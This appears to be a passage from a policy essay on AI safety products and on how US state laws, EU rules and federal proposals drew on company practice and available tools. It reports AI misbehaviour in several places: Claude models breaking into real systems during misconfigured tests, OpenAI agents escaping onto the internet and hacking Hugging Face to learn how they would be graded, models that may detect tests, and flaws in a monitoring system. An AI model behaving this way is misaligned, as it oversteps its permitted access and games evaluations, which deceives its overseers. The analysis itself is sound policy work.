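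A few early customers have less influence on the floor in a small industry. For industries with fewer than 30 plants, the law on toxic air pollutants sets the floor at the average emissions of the best five. If an industry has only five plants, that average includes the laggards. Suppose each plant emits 10 tonnes and one buys the device, which cuts its emissions to 1 tonne. The floor falls only to 8.2 tonnes. It reaches 1 tonne only when all five have bought the device, and by then the mandate doesn't require any of them to cut further.

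## AI safety products on sale and what they can show

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are about as few as the plants in the last example. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered four of them: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google, Meta and OpenAI. If one of them bought a safety product early, that would do little to raise a requirement based on average practice. The first premise also assumes that someone sells a product that reduces the risk, and no developer can become a customer until someone does.

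Most companies that use AI build chatbots, coding tools and other services on someone else's model, and they are probably a larger market for safety products than frontier developers are. Mawby and Landes's essay for BlueDot Impact suggests selling frontier developers tools for testing and understanding their models, and selling other companies filters, monitoring and red-teaming (paid attempts to make a system misbehave). It also suggests audits and insurance, which would reward safer models. Ralston's fund also backs less obvious products, such as a cryptographic way to prove where in the world an AI model is running.

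### Content filters

A content filter is a separate model that screens what users type, what the AI answers, or both. It sorts text into categories such as hate speech or self-harm, and the service can block text in forbidden categories. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes filtering services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Jigsaw, and Meta's Llama Guard does the same job. Filters mainly address misuse and offensive content, and they can't show whether the model behind them has dangerous aims.

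*AprielGuard* (2025) says that the widely used services often fall short as safeguards for generative AI, though the paper also introduces a competing filter. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) gives reasons that apply to any brand. A filter covers only the categories on its list, and it learns them from a limited set of labelled examples, so it can miss subtle harm or harm in other languages. Setting a filter to catch more harmful text usually makes it block more harmless text too.

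*Poly-Guard* (2025) therefore measures recall, the share of harmful messages that a filter catches, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. It also reports the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful. A regulator would have to be careful with the F1 score because it depends on how common harmful messages are. The table shows an invented filter that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones.

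| | Test set, half of it harmful | Real traffic, 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 450 of 500 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 5 of 500 | 9,990 of 999,000 |
| Precision | 99% | 8% |
| F1 score | 0.94 | 0.15 |

The filter is equally good in both columns, but its vendor could advertise the 0.94. A regulator could avoid this by setting a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate, and testing filters on messages that no vendor has seen. The rule for child-resistant caps also limits both kinds of failure.

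Filters also categorize harm differently. To compare products, *LionGuard 2* (2025) had to match each one's categories to its own, and at least one category, the promotion of extremist content, had no counterpart. *Poly-Guard* adds that Microsoft's and Amazon's filters don't provide confidence scores, so outsiders can't compare them at the same sensitivity. A regulator could avoid both problems by publishing its own categories and checking only whether a filter blocks each message.

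### Testing and monitoring

Outside evaluators test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack, and red teams look for ways past its safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators the company works with.

The tests can be faulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet.

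Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and found three. The fourth came to light only after Anthropic began assembling transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. An outside supplier's mistake had helped cause the harm, and the work for METR, another outside evaluator, helped uncover more of it.

Even a well-built test can mislead if a model behaves differently during testing. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives an early example from simulated evolution. A researcher tested each mutated organism in isolation and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it, but they reproduced ever faster outside it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the company's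 models may be aware of tests more often than it believes.

*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a July meeting of nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities and governments, mentions further weaknesses in testing. Some tests give a model only a fraction of the computing power it has in real use. Others depend on human experts to grade answers, although the models have already surpassed those experts.

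Monitoring products record what a deployed AI system does, and warn staff or stop the system when something looks wrong. Businesses buy them to catch errors and misuse. Frontier developers also need to catch AI agents that exceed their instructions. Anthropic's report describes the company's system for doing this, which automatically reviews actions after they happen and uses classifiers to block some actions immediately.

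In-house monitoring has weaknesses as well. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new vulnerabilities when it stress-tested OpenAI's system in a pilot exercise. A regulator could test commercial monitors in a similar way, by having AI agents attempt forbidden actions in a closed copy of a company's systems and counting how many the monitor catches, much as researchers once lit fires in condemned houses to test smoke alarms. The count would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers had thought of.

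### Certificates, insurance and content marks

An auditor can certify that a company follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard covers things like a company's policies, responsibilities and risk reviews, but it doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. Customers learn from the certificate that the company has an organised way of managing AI, which is useful to know, but such a company can still sell an unsafe model.

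Insurance can give a private company a financial reason to check safety. Ralston's fund has invested in the AI Underwriting Company, which is developing insurance standards for AI agents. An insurer can charge less to customers who meet such a standard, and it loses money if the standard is too weak. Car insurers' crash tests similarly pushed carmakers to improve automatic braking, but those insurers had decades of claims to learn from. Claims over AI agents are recent, and insurers can't learn much from them about a disaster that has never happened. Korzekwa points out that the harm from such a disaster would fall almost entirely on outsiders. A liability policy would pay them only if the law held the developer responsible, and then only up to the policy's limit.

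Tools for marking AI-generated content address a different risk, that people will mistake fake images, recordings or text for real ones. Some attach a signed record of where a file came from, while others hide a pattern in the content that a detector can find. AI companies, publishers and online platforms can use them. But editing or copying a file can remove the record or weaken the pattern, and someone who wants to deceive people can choose an AI system that adds no mark. A mark is therefore good evidence that AI made the content, but unmarked content may still be AI-generated.

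The table applies the stages of availability to these products.

| Product | How available it is | What a regulator could test |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Several suppliers, affordable for most firms | Harmful messages caught and harmless ones blocked |
| Content marking | Several suppliers | Share of marks that survive common edits |
| Monitoring of ordinary AI services | Several suppliers | Share of staged violations caught |
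| Monitoring inside frontier developers | In use, but largely built in-house | The same, given access to the developer's systems |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | Several suppliers, with limited capacity for frontier models | Whether the tests took place, and results for specific dangers |
| Audits and certification | Several suppliers | Whether the company follows a process |
| Insurance | Few suppliers, standards still in development | Whether the company has cover |

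Content filters are the best candidates for a performance standard, followed by content marking and the monitoring of ordinary services. The first premise is therefore reasonable for everyday risks such as abusive content and simple misuse. For the severe risks that most worry people in AI safety, the available products mainly give a company information about a danger rather than remove it.

### What nobody can buy

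No supplier can certify that a frontier model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intend, because nobody knows how to check this reliably. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, a researcher posting as evhub rates most current models as pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

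Anthropic's *Risk Report* relies on argument where a test would be better. One of its main claims is that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears across many situations. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way the company trained these particular models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each reason alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger claim if they don't share a weakness, but a model that was good at hiding its aims could make several of them look stronger than they are.

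METR's reviews show how much an outsider can add. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

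This kind of assurance goes out of date quickly. If a model is safe mainly because it can't yet do enough damage, that is little evidence that the next model will be safe. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, though METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

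In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict on Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude automating research and development was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field.

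These reviews were useful because they found errors and gave reasons for doubt that were missing from Anthropic's own conclusions. But a regulator can't easily turn a finding like "probably low, for reasons other than those given" into a standard that other companies must meet.

Limited access was part of the problem. The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it asked only for minor changes. That month, Anthropic began giving METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. In the same article, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform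 for sharing AI models, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily mean that the public learns more. Anthropic shared a lot of private data with METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a respectable reason, and METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

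It is also doubtful that outside assurance of this quality can be an ordinary product. Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't depend financially on the company it evaluates, a condition that a startup relying on fees from four or five frontier developers would struggle to meet. METR, a nonprofit, announced in August 2026 that it had received funding commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. That money probably helps a lot to keep METR independent, and few startups could raise it without promising investors a return.

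### Weak products and easy targets

Mawby and Landes write that "Revenue is a reality check", because customers buy only what they want. But a company may want a safety product mainly to look safe, and if it can't tell a good product from a bad one, it will probably choose the cheaper. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, an essay with a similar message, expects this "safety-washing" to increase. It proposes that serious people enter the market and compete, but that won't help much if customers can't recognise the serious products.

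Independent testing is a better answer. A government could set minimum standards for filters and monitors without making anyone buy them, as Congress did for seat belts in 1963. Cotra suggests that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible with their verdicts, so that other scientists can see which evaluators are too friendly to the companies. Anthropic's redactions in November show how hard that will be.

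A mandate could also direct money and attention to whatever is easiest to sell. Content filters are easy to buy and test, so a legislature might require them and consider AI safety dealt with, even though filters do little about misaligned models. It might likewise require tests before a model's release. METR (2026) argued in a June progress report that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looks much more promising for misalignment than the usual practice of assessing one model when it goes public. A law requiring the usual practice would create customers for the less promising service.

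The startup essay acknowledges a version of this worry, that companies will develop methods that work on today's models but fail on more capable ones. It argues that people can probably detect when a method stops working, and that methods can improve through use. This seems right for filters, whose failures are often visible. It is much less reassuring for hidden misalignment, because a failed method could produce the same clean result as a successful one.

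### Safety tools that speed up AI

A commenter on Mawby and Landes's essay raised the more basic objection that AI's mistakes and misalignment significantly slow its development. The commenter argued that products that fix these problems would let companies move faster and make AI more useful for things like mass surveillance and highly persuasive advertising. Someone defending the essay replied that companies race because of money and national security, and would do so with or without better safety research.

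Ralston, who is on the other side of the argument, agrees with the commenter about the mechanism. He writes that the acceleration everyone wants "will stall" unless someone reduces AI's risks, and offers this as a reason to invest. Recent events support them both. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each reported slowing a stage of training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. Better safety tools might have let both companies continue at full speed.

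The startup essay replies that far more people already work on making AI more capable than on making it safe, so a few safety companies would speed up capabilities very little. It also cites a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. Those researchers were partly judging their own work, but the point about how many more people work on capabilities is fair.

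Safety tools that speed up development do little harm if they also remove the danger. A product that prevents embarrassing mistakes but doesn't address severe risks is more worrying, because it would remove a reason for caution without making the most dangerous failures less likely. Most of the products companies can buy today are closer to this second kind.

### Harm before anything is for sale

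Korzekwa argued in 2023 that governments shouldn't rely on treating AI like an ordinary product. A faulty brake line threatens the public only once the car is on the road, but a capable AI system could cause serious harm while its developer is still building and testing it. A safety check just before release would then come too late.

That has since happened, though so far without a catastrophe. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation would grade them. Claude's break-ins also happened during testing, when the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. The OpenAI incident helped bring the subject to Congress. METR's president discussed the incident and similar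 risks across the industry at a Senate hearing on September 30 (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

Korzekwa accepts that rules modelled on product safety could be part of a good policy. Governments can also regulate what happens before a sale, as OSHA did when it limited vinyl chloride in the air of the plants that made it. A mandate could require a frontier developer to monitor its agents and isolate its test systems from the first day of training. But it would apply to the few companies that already build these safeguards for themselves, and they might well meet the requirement with their own technology instead of buying products, as carmakers did in 1964.

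## What AI laws require and where the requirements came from

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as the first US state law on the severe risks of frontier AI. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a written policy on how they assess and limit those risks. Several of them had been publishing such frameworks voluntarily since 2023, so California could copy an existing practice.

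### What SB 53 took from the companies

The law replaced SB 1047, a more demanding 2024 bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. That bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Under the group's approach, which became known as "trust but verify," companies design and publish their own safety practices, and outsiders check them.

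*SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the bill's requirements. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must explain in their frameworks, among other things, how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how they address that risk, and how they use outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

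These companies must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own framework.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses those thresholds, so the law doesn't set a level of safety.

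The thresholds came from company documents. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited reports in which Google and OpenAI had compared their models with thresholds the companies had set. It called such thresholds "ubiquitous" in the field, and Wiener agreed to add them to the bill. The committee also proposed a revenue cut-off of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently used in its transparency proposal. Legislators later raised the cut-off to $500 million.

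Anthropic supported the bill and wrote to the committee that it "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says only that the major companies "already claim to follow" these practices.

Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, agrees that SB 53 formalises what a few developers were doing, but argues that it also binds those that did less. Tran's example is xAI, which critics had accused of opaque safety testing and a lack of public reporting. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes most of the covered companies as already publishing safety policies and model reports, "albeit inconsistently". Under SB 53, these companies too can be fined if they skip a report or ignore their own policies.

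This reply is correct but incomplete, because SB 53 only requires xAI to publish a framework and follow it, not to match Anthropic's. If the law on toxic air pollutants worked this way, each plant would choose its own limit and keep to it instead of having to match the cleanest plants. SB 53 is therefore weaker than an ordinary practice-based standard, since it requires other companies to write frameworks as the leaders do, but not to make them as strict.

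Publication could still raise the level indirectly. Transformer suggests that judges and juries might use the published policies to decide what counts as reasonable care. A developer with an unusually weak framework could then be held liable, as the owners of the tugs without radios were, but only after someone had been harmed and had sued.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The RAISE Act was stricter. It barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", required annual independent audits, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

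City & State (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over the Act with a text nearly identical to SB 53, which California had changed significantly "at the behest of the wealthy and powerful AI developers". She signed the original Act in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The amended Act copies SB 53's framework requirements and its definition of catastrophic risk. It drops the release ban and the audits, and its maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and let a new office in its Department of Financial Services write further rules. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

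Companies wrote frameworks, California made them compulsory, and New York copied California's requirement. A better safety product on sale in 2025 would have had little chance to influence New York's law, because the negotiations were mostly about how closely to follow California's.

Copying also changed the politics. Tran reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53. But by the time Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026, OpenAI was endorsing the three states' approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company that already complies with one such law has much less to lose from a similar law than from one with different requirements.

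### Why the audits disappeared

Audits are the part of these laws that most clearly needed something to buy. A developer can write its own framework, but it can't be its own independent auditor. The proposals had mixed fortunes:

| Bill | Audit requirement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Annual, from 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53, July 2025 version | Annual, from 2030 | Audits removed in September 2025 |
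| New York RAISE Act, original version | Annual | Audits removed in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual, from 2028 | Became law in July 2026 |
| New York S. 10373 | Annual, by state-accredited verifiers from 2029 | Introduced in May 2026 |

A shortage of auditors was a stated reason for delaying audits in California, but not for dropping them. SB 53 had no audit requirement at first. When the committee proposed one in July 2025, it acknowledged concerns about "the underdevelopment of the AI auditing market". Commenters on the expert group's draft report had mentioned an immature evaluation industry, a lack of standards, and evaluators' difficulty getting access to models. The committee therefore set a start date of 2030, to give the auditing industry about four years to grow.

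Its reasoning was almost the opposite of Mawby and Landes's. It argued that governments should encourage markets that serve the public good when economic forces don't support them, and expected the requirement to help create the auditors. The Clean Air Act created a market for catalytic converters in the same way, though California would have given its suppliers more time.

The audit requirement lasted less than two months. The committee's September analysis lists its removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with the higher revenue cut-off and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list doesn't mention a lack of auditors, and a shortage in 2025 would have been an odd reason to cancel a duty that would not have begun until 2030. Opponents may still have raised the point in private. Their letter in the September analysis doesn't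 mention audits, but they wrote it after the requirement had been removed.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December still required annual audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley describes the later removal of this requirement as bringing the Act into line with California's law and gives no other reason. If that was the reason, New York dropped its audit requirement largely because California had already dropped its own.

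Illinois is the best test of the shortage argument, because opponents there made it openly and lost. In *NC Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (2026), the technology trade group NetChoice complained that the bill was "Mandating Nonexistent Infrastructure" and that neither developers nor the auditing profession could meet its deadline. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* quotes one critic who saw nothing in the bill to stop a next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators responded by defining who could conduct the audits and moving the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic was among those who asked for amendments.

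The law Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 is the first in any state to require these audits. Auditors must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Few such standards exist for AI, so auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves. They will report whether a developer has substantially complied with the Act, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

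These audits won't raise safety much on their own. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says they confirm that companies comply "with their own standards". A developer with a poor framework could therefore pass an audit by following it.

Other states are starting with the supply of auditors. In September 2026, California passed two laws that create a framework for organisations that assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits. The laws regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license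 auditors.

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require developers to get an annual outside check as soon as the law applied, while the state set up a system for accrediting verifiers. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From January 2029, only checks by accredited verifiers would count. This looks like a sensible way to handle the shortage of verifiers, because the first audits would give the state some experience to base its standards on. The risk is that developers would choose the least demanding verifiers in the early years.

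In these debates, the shortage of auditors mostly affected when a requirement would start and who could do the audits. It also gave opponents a good argument, which more auditors would have weakened. But the shortage can't explain why California removed a requirement that had allowed over four years for the auditing industry to grow while Illinois passed one that allowed 18 months, since both states would draw on the same auditors.

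Auditors would also have few customers. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, and the Illinois law uses the same revenue and computing thresholds. Auditing each company annually could support a handful of specialist firms, but hardly an industry. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November review of how to implement SB 53, still lists a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" among California's needs.

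### The EU's definition of the state of the art

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. In September 2025 Transformer reported that most frontier developers except Meta had signed. The code requires signatories to write safety frameworks and model reports, as SB 53 does, but it doesn't require them to publish these documents in full.

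The code's distinction between "best practice" and the "state of the art" is almost the same as the one between existing practice and safety capacity. It defines best practice as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risk. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which by definition goes beyond best practice. For some duties, including model evaluations, the code sets the state of the art as the standard. As written, the code therefore comes closer than SB 53 to the fourth premise, that governments set mandates at the level the best available methods make possible.

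In practice the difference may be smaller. Much of the leading research on testing frontier models happens inside the companies the code regulates, so they strongly influence where the forefront appears to be. Like the carmakers in the 1960s, a developer might prefer not to publicize a method it would have to use on every model. The European Commission's AI Office would need its own experts, or good outside ones, to notice that a developer was withholding a method.

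The code also generally calls for developers to use independent outside evaluators, but makes an exception for a developer that looked early enough and found no qualified ones. Each new qualified evaluator would make that exception harder to claim, which would tighten the requirement without any amendment to the code. This is a better opening for Mawby and Landes's startups than anything in SB 53, as long as regulators check how hard a developer looked and what access it offered evaluators.

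### High-risk rules without standards

The AI Act set requirements for "high-risk" systems before anyone had agreed how to measure compliance. The requirements cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit decisions, school admissions and policing, and AI in products such as medical devices. Companies must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight, and make the systems accurate and robust.

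The Act mostly leaves it to technical standards to set how accurate and robust an AI system must be. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards, and a company that follows an approved one can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The standards were due in 2025 but fell well behind schedule, and companies complained that they would have to comply without knowing what the law required of them.

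In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the rules' start date depend on when standards and other support were available. The rules would apply six months after the Commission confirmed this, or 12 months after for AI built into regulated products. Even without that confirmation, they would apply from December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

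The European Parliament and the member states' governments dropped the trigger and kept the two final dates as fixed deadlines. This was probably the better choice, because companies help write the standards, and some of those that would have to comply could have delayed the trigger by slowing that work. A similar arrangement has left the US copyright law on "standard technical measures" unused since 1998. With fixed dates, a company gains much less from slow standards, although the EU has now postponed the rules once and companies may expect another postponement.

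The delay gives some support to the second premise, since a mandate was held up because companies lacked an agreed test, as carmakers did under the first airbag rule. But an agreed test is not the kind of thing a startup can supply, and vendors were already selling compliance software and audits for high-risk AI.

### Marks on AI-generated content

Rules on marking AI-generated content are the likeliest case in AI of supply coming before a mandate. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded a coalition that published an open standard for signed records of origin. Google introduced SynthID, its hidden watermark for AI-generated images, in August 2023. The main laws followed:

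- The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that make generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. This duty began in August 2026, with a few months' grace for systems already on the market.
- California's AI Transparency Act, also passed in 2024, covers generative AI with more than a million monthly users. The provider must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool to detect it. Legislators later moved its start from January to August 2026.
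- China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. They require visible labels in many cases and a record in the file's metadata, and online platforms must check files for that record.

The available tools seem to have influenced what these laws require. California left out text, which is much harder to mark than images. The EU included text, but requires marking to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. California similarly requires marks to be very hard to remove, to the extent feasible. If someone invents a more durable mark, both laws could become stricter without amendment, as a "best available technology" limit can.

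The case fits Mawby and Landes less well in other ways. The coalition's standard is free to use, and Google built its watermark for its own products, so a developer can comply without buying anything. The timing is also less clear than the dates suggest. China already had rules on labelling synthetic media in January 2023, before SynthID existed. That July, while US and European legislators were debating deepfakes, leading US developers promised the White House they would develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. Some of the supply was therefore probably a response to expected regulation, as with seat belt anchor points and age checks.

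Still, the tools must have made these laws easier to pass, because legislators who wanted to require marks in 2024 could point to several working systems. They had no working system to point to if they wanted to require proof that a model was aligned.

### The federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer described them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

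Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

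These proposals go far beyond what developers do now, and parts of them depend on evaluations that nobody can yet perform reliably. To approve a model under the MONITOR Act, officials would need to tell an acceptable model from a dangerous one. They could do some of this for specific abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, but for hidden misalignment they would have to rely on the kind of argument that METR found inadequate in Anthropic's risk report. An approval system can still work with poor tests if the regulator rejects any model it is unsure about, but it would then reject many models, and companies would press it to loosen its standards.

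The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would need to be numerous, expert and independent. Giving every frontier developer an evaluation team the size of METR's team at Anthropic might take only a few dozen people, but the government would be competing for them with the companies they would inspect. A limit on capability growth would need an agreed measure of capability that companies couldn't easily game. Most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months, which is little time to hire the evaluators and agree on the measure.

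Liability needs much less preparation, because a court can judge the harm after it happens. A duty to report incidents also needs much less preparation. If Congress wanted to act before evaluations improved, these would be the easiest parts to put into effect.

### Sorting the requirements

The table sorts the main requirements by source. A requirement is ahead of both developer practice and available products if developers weren't generally meeting it and no supplier offered an adequate way to meet it.

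| Requirement | Main source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (California, New York, Illinois) | Existing practice | Law |
| Publish a risk summary with each new frontier model (the same states) | Existing practice | Law |
| Use state-of-the-art evaluations (EU code) | Existing practice, and research beyond it | Voluntary code, backed by law |
| Mark AI-generated content (EU, California, China) | Available tools, mostly free or built in-house | Law |
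| Report serious incidents to the state | Reporting systems in other industries | Law |
| Annual independent audit (Illinois) | Ahead of both, though some evaluators exist | Law, from 2028 |
| High-risk rules (EU) | Partly ahead of both, since standards were missing | Law, postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| No release at unreasonable risk (original RAISE Act) | Ahead of both | Removed |
| Government approval before release (MONITOR Act) | Ahead of both | Proposal |

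Incident reporting fits none of the three categories well. The idea came largely from reporting practices in other fields, such as reports of medical complications and faulty equipment. A company doesn't need a special product to send a report.

The requirements taken from existing practice became law quickly and with few changes. Legislators have postponed, removed or not yet passed most of the requirements that went beyond both existing practice and available safety tools. Illinois's audits are the main exception. Strictness may partly explain this pattern, since developers have more reason to fight a ban than a duty to publish what they already write. Either way, only the marking rules depended much on a safety tool that was already available.

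### When companies weaken their commitments

A law based on existing practice has a further problem if the practice can get worse, as SB 53 allows. A developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can punish a developer for breaking a commitment in its framework, but not for removing the commitment first.

The companies had already made some of their promises conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, stating that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic warned that without the law, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Anthropic weakened one of its best-known commitments five months after Newsom signed the bill.

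In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed not to train or release models above certain capability levels until it had matching safeguards. In Version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic no longer makes a general promise to do this even if other developers don't. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from the stronger ones it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

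That argument is serious, and it is also a good argument for a mandate, because a law could hold less careful developers to the same rule. But a law based on what developers already do couldn't easily impose that rule once the most careful company has dropped the commitment, because legislators can no longer point to a leading developer that keeps it. The original RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky releases would have imposed a limit of this general kind on everyone, but New York removed the ban a month after Anthropic's change.

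Anthropic's new policy introduced regular risk reports with outside review, which led to METR's criticisms of the company. The policy weakened the company's commitment to hold back a model but improved its transparency, which is the part that SB 53 protects.

SB 53 may discourage ambitious promises. Suppose one developer promises outside tests every three months in its framework, and another promises them "where appropriate". If both test twice a year, the first has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million for each violation, while the second has done nothing wrong. A cautious lawyer would advise the first developer to adopt the vaguer wording. The penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue, but the bad publicity might still hurt it.

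Audits would help more with vague promises than with weak ones. California's 2030 audits would have checked whether a framework was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions. Under New York's new bill, verifiers would say where a framework needs more detail. Neither would let an auditor reject a clear framework for being inadequate.

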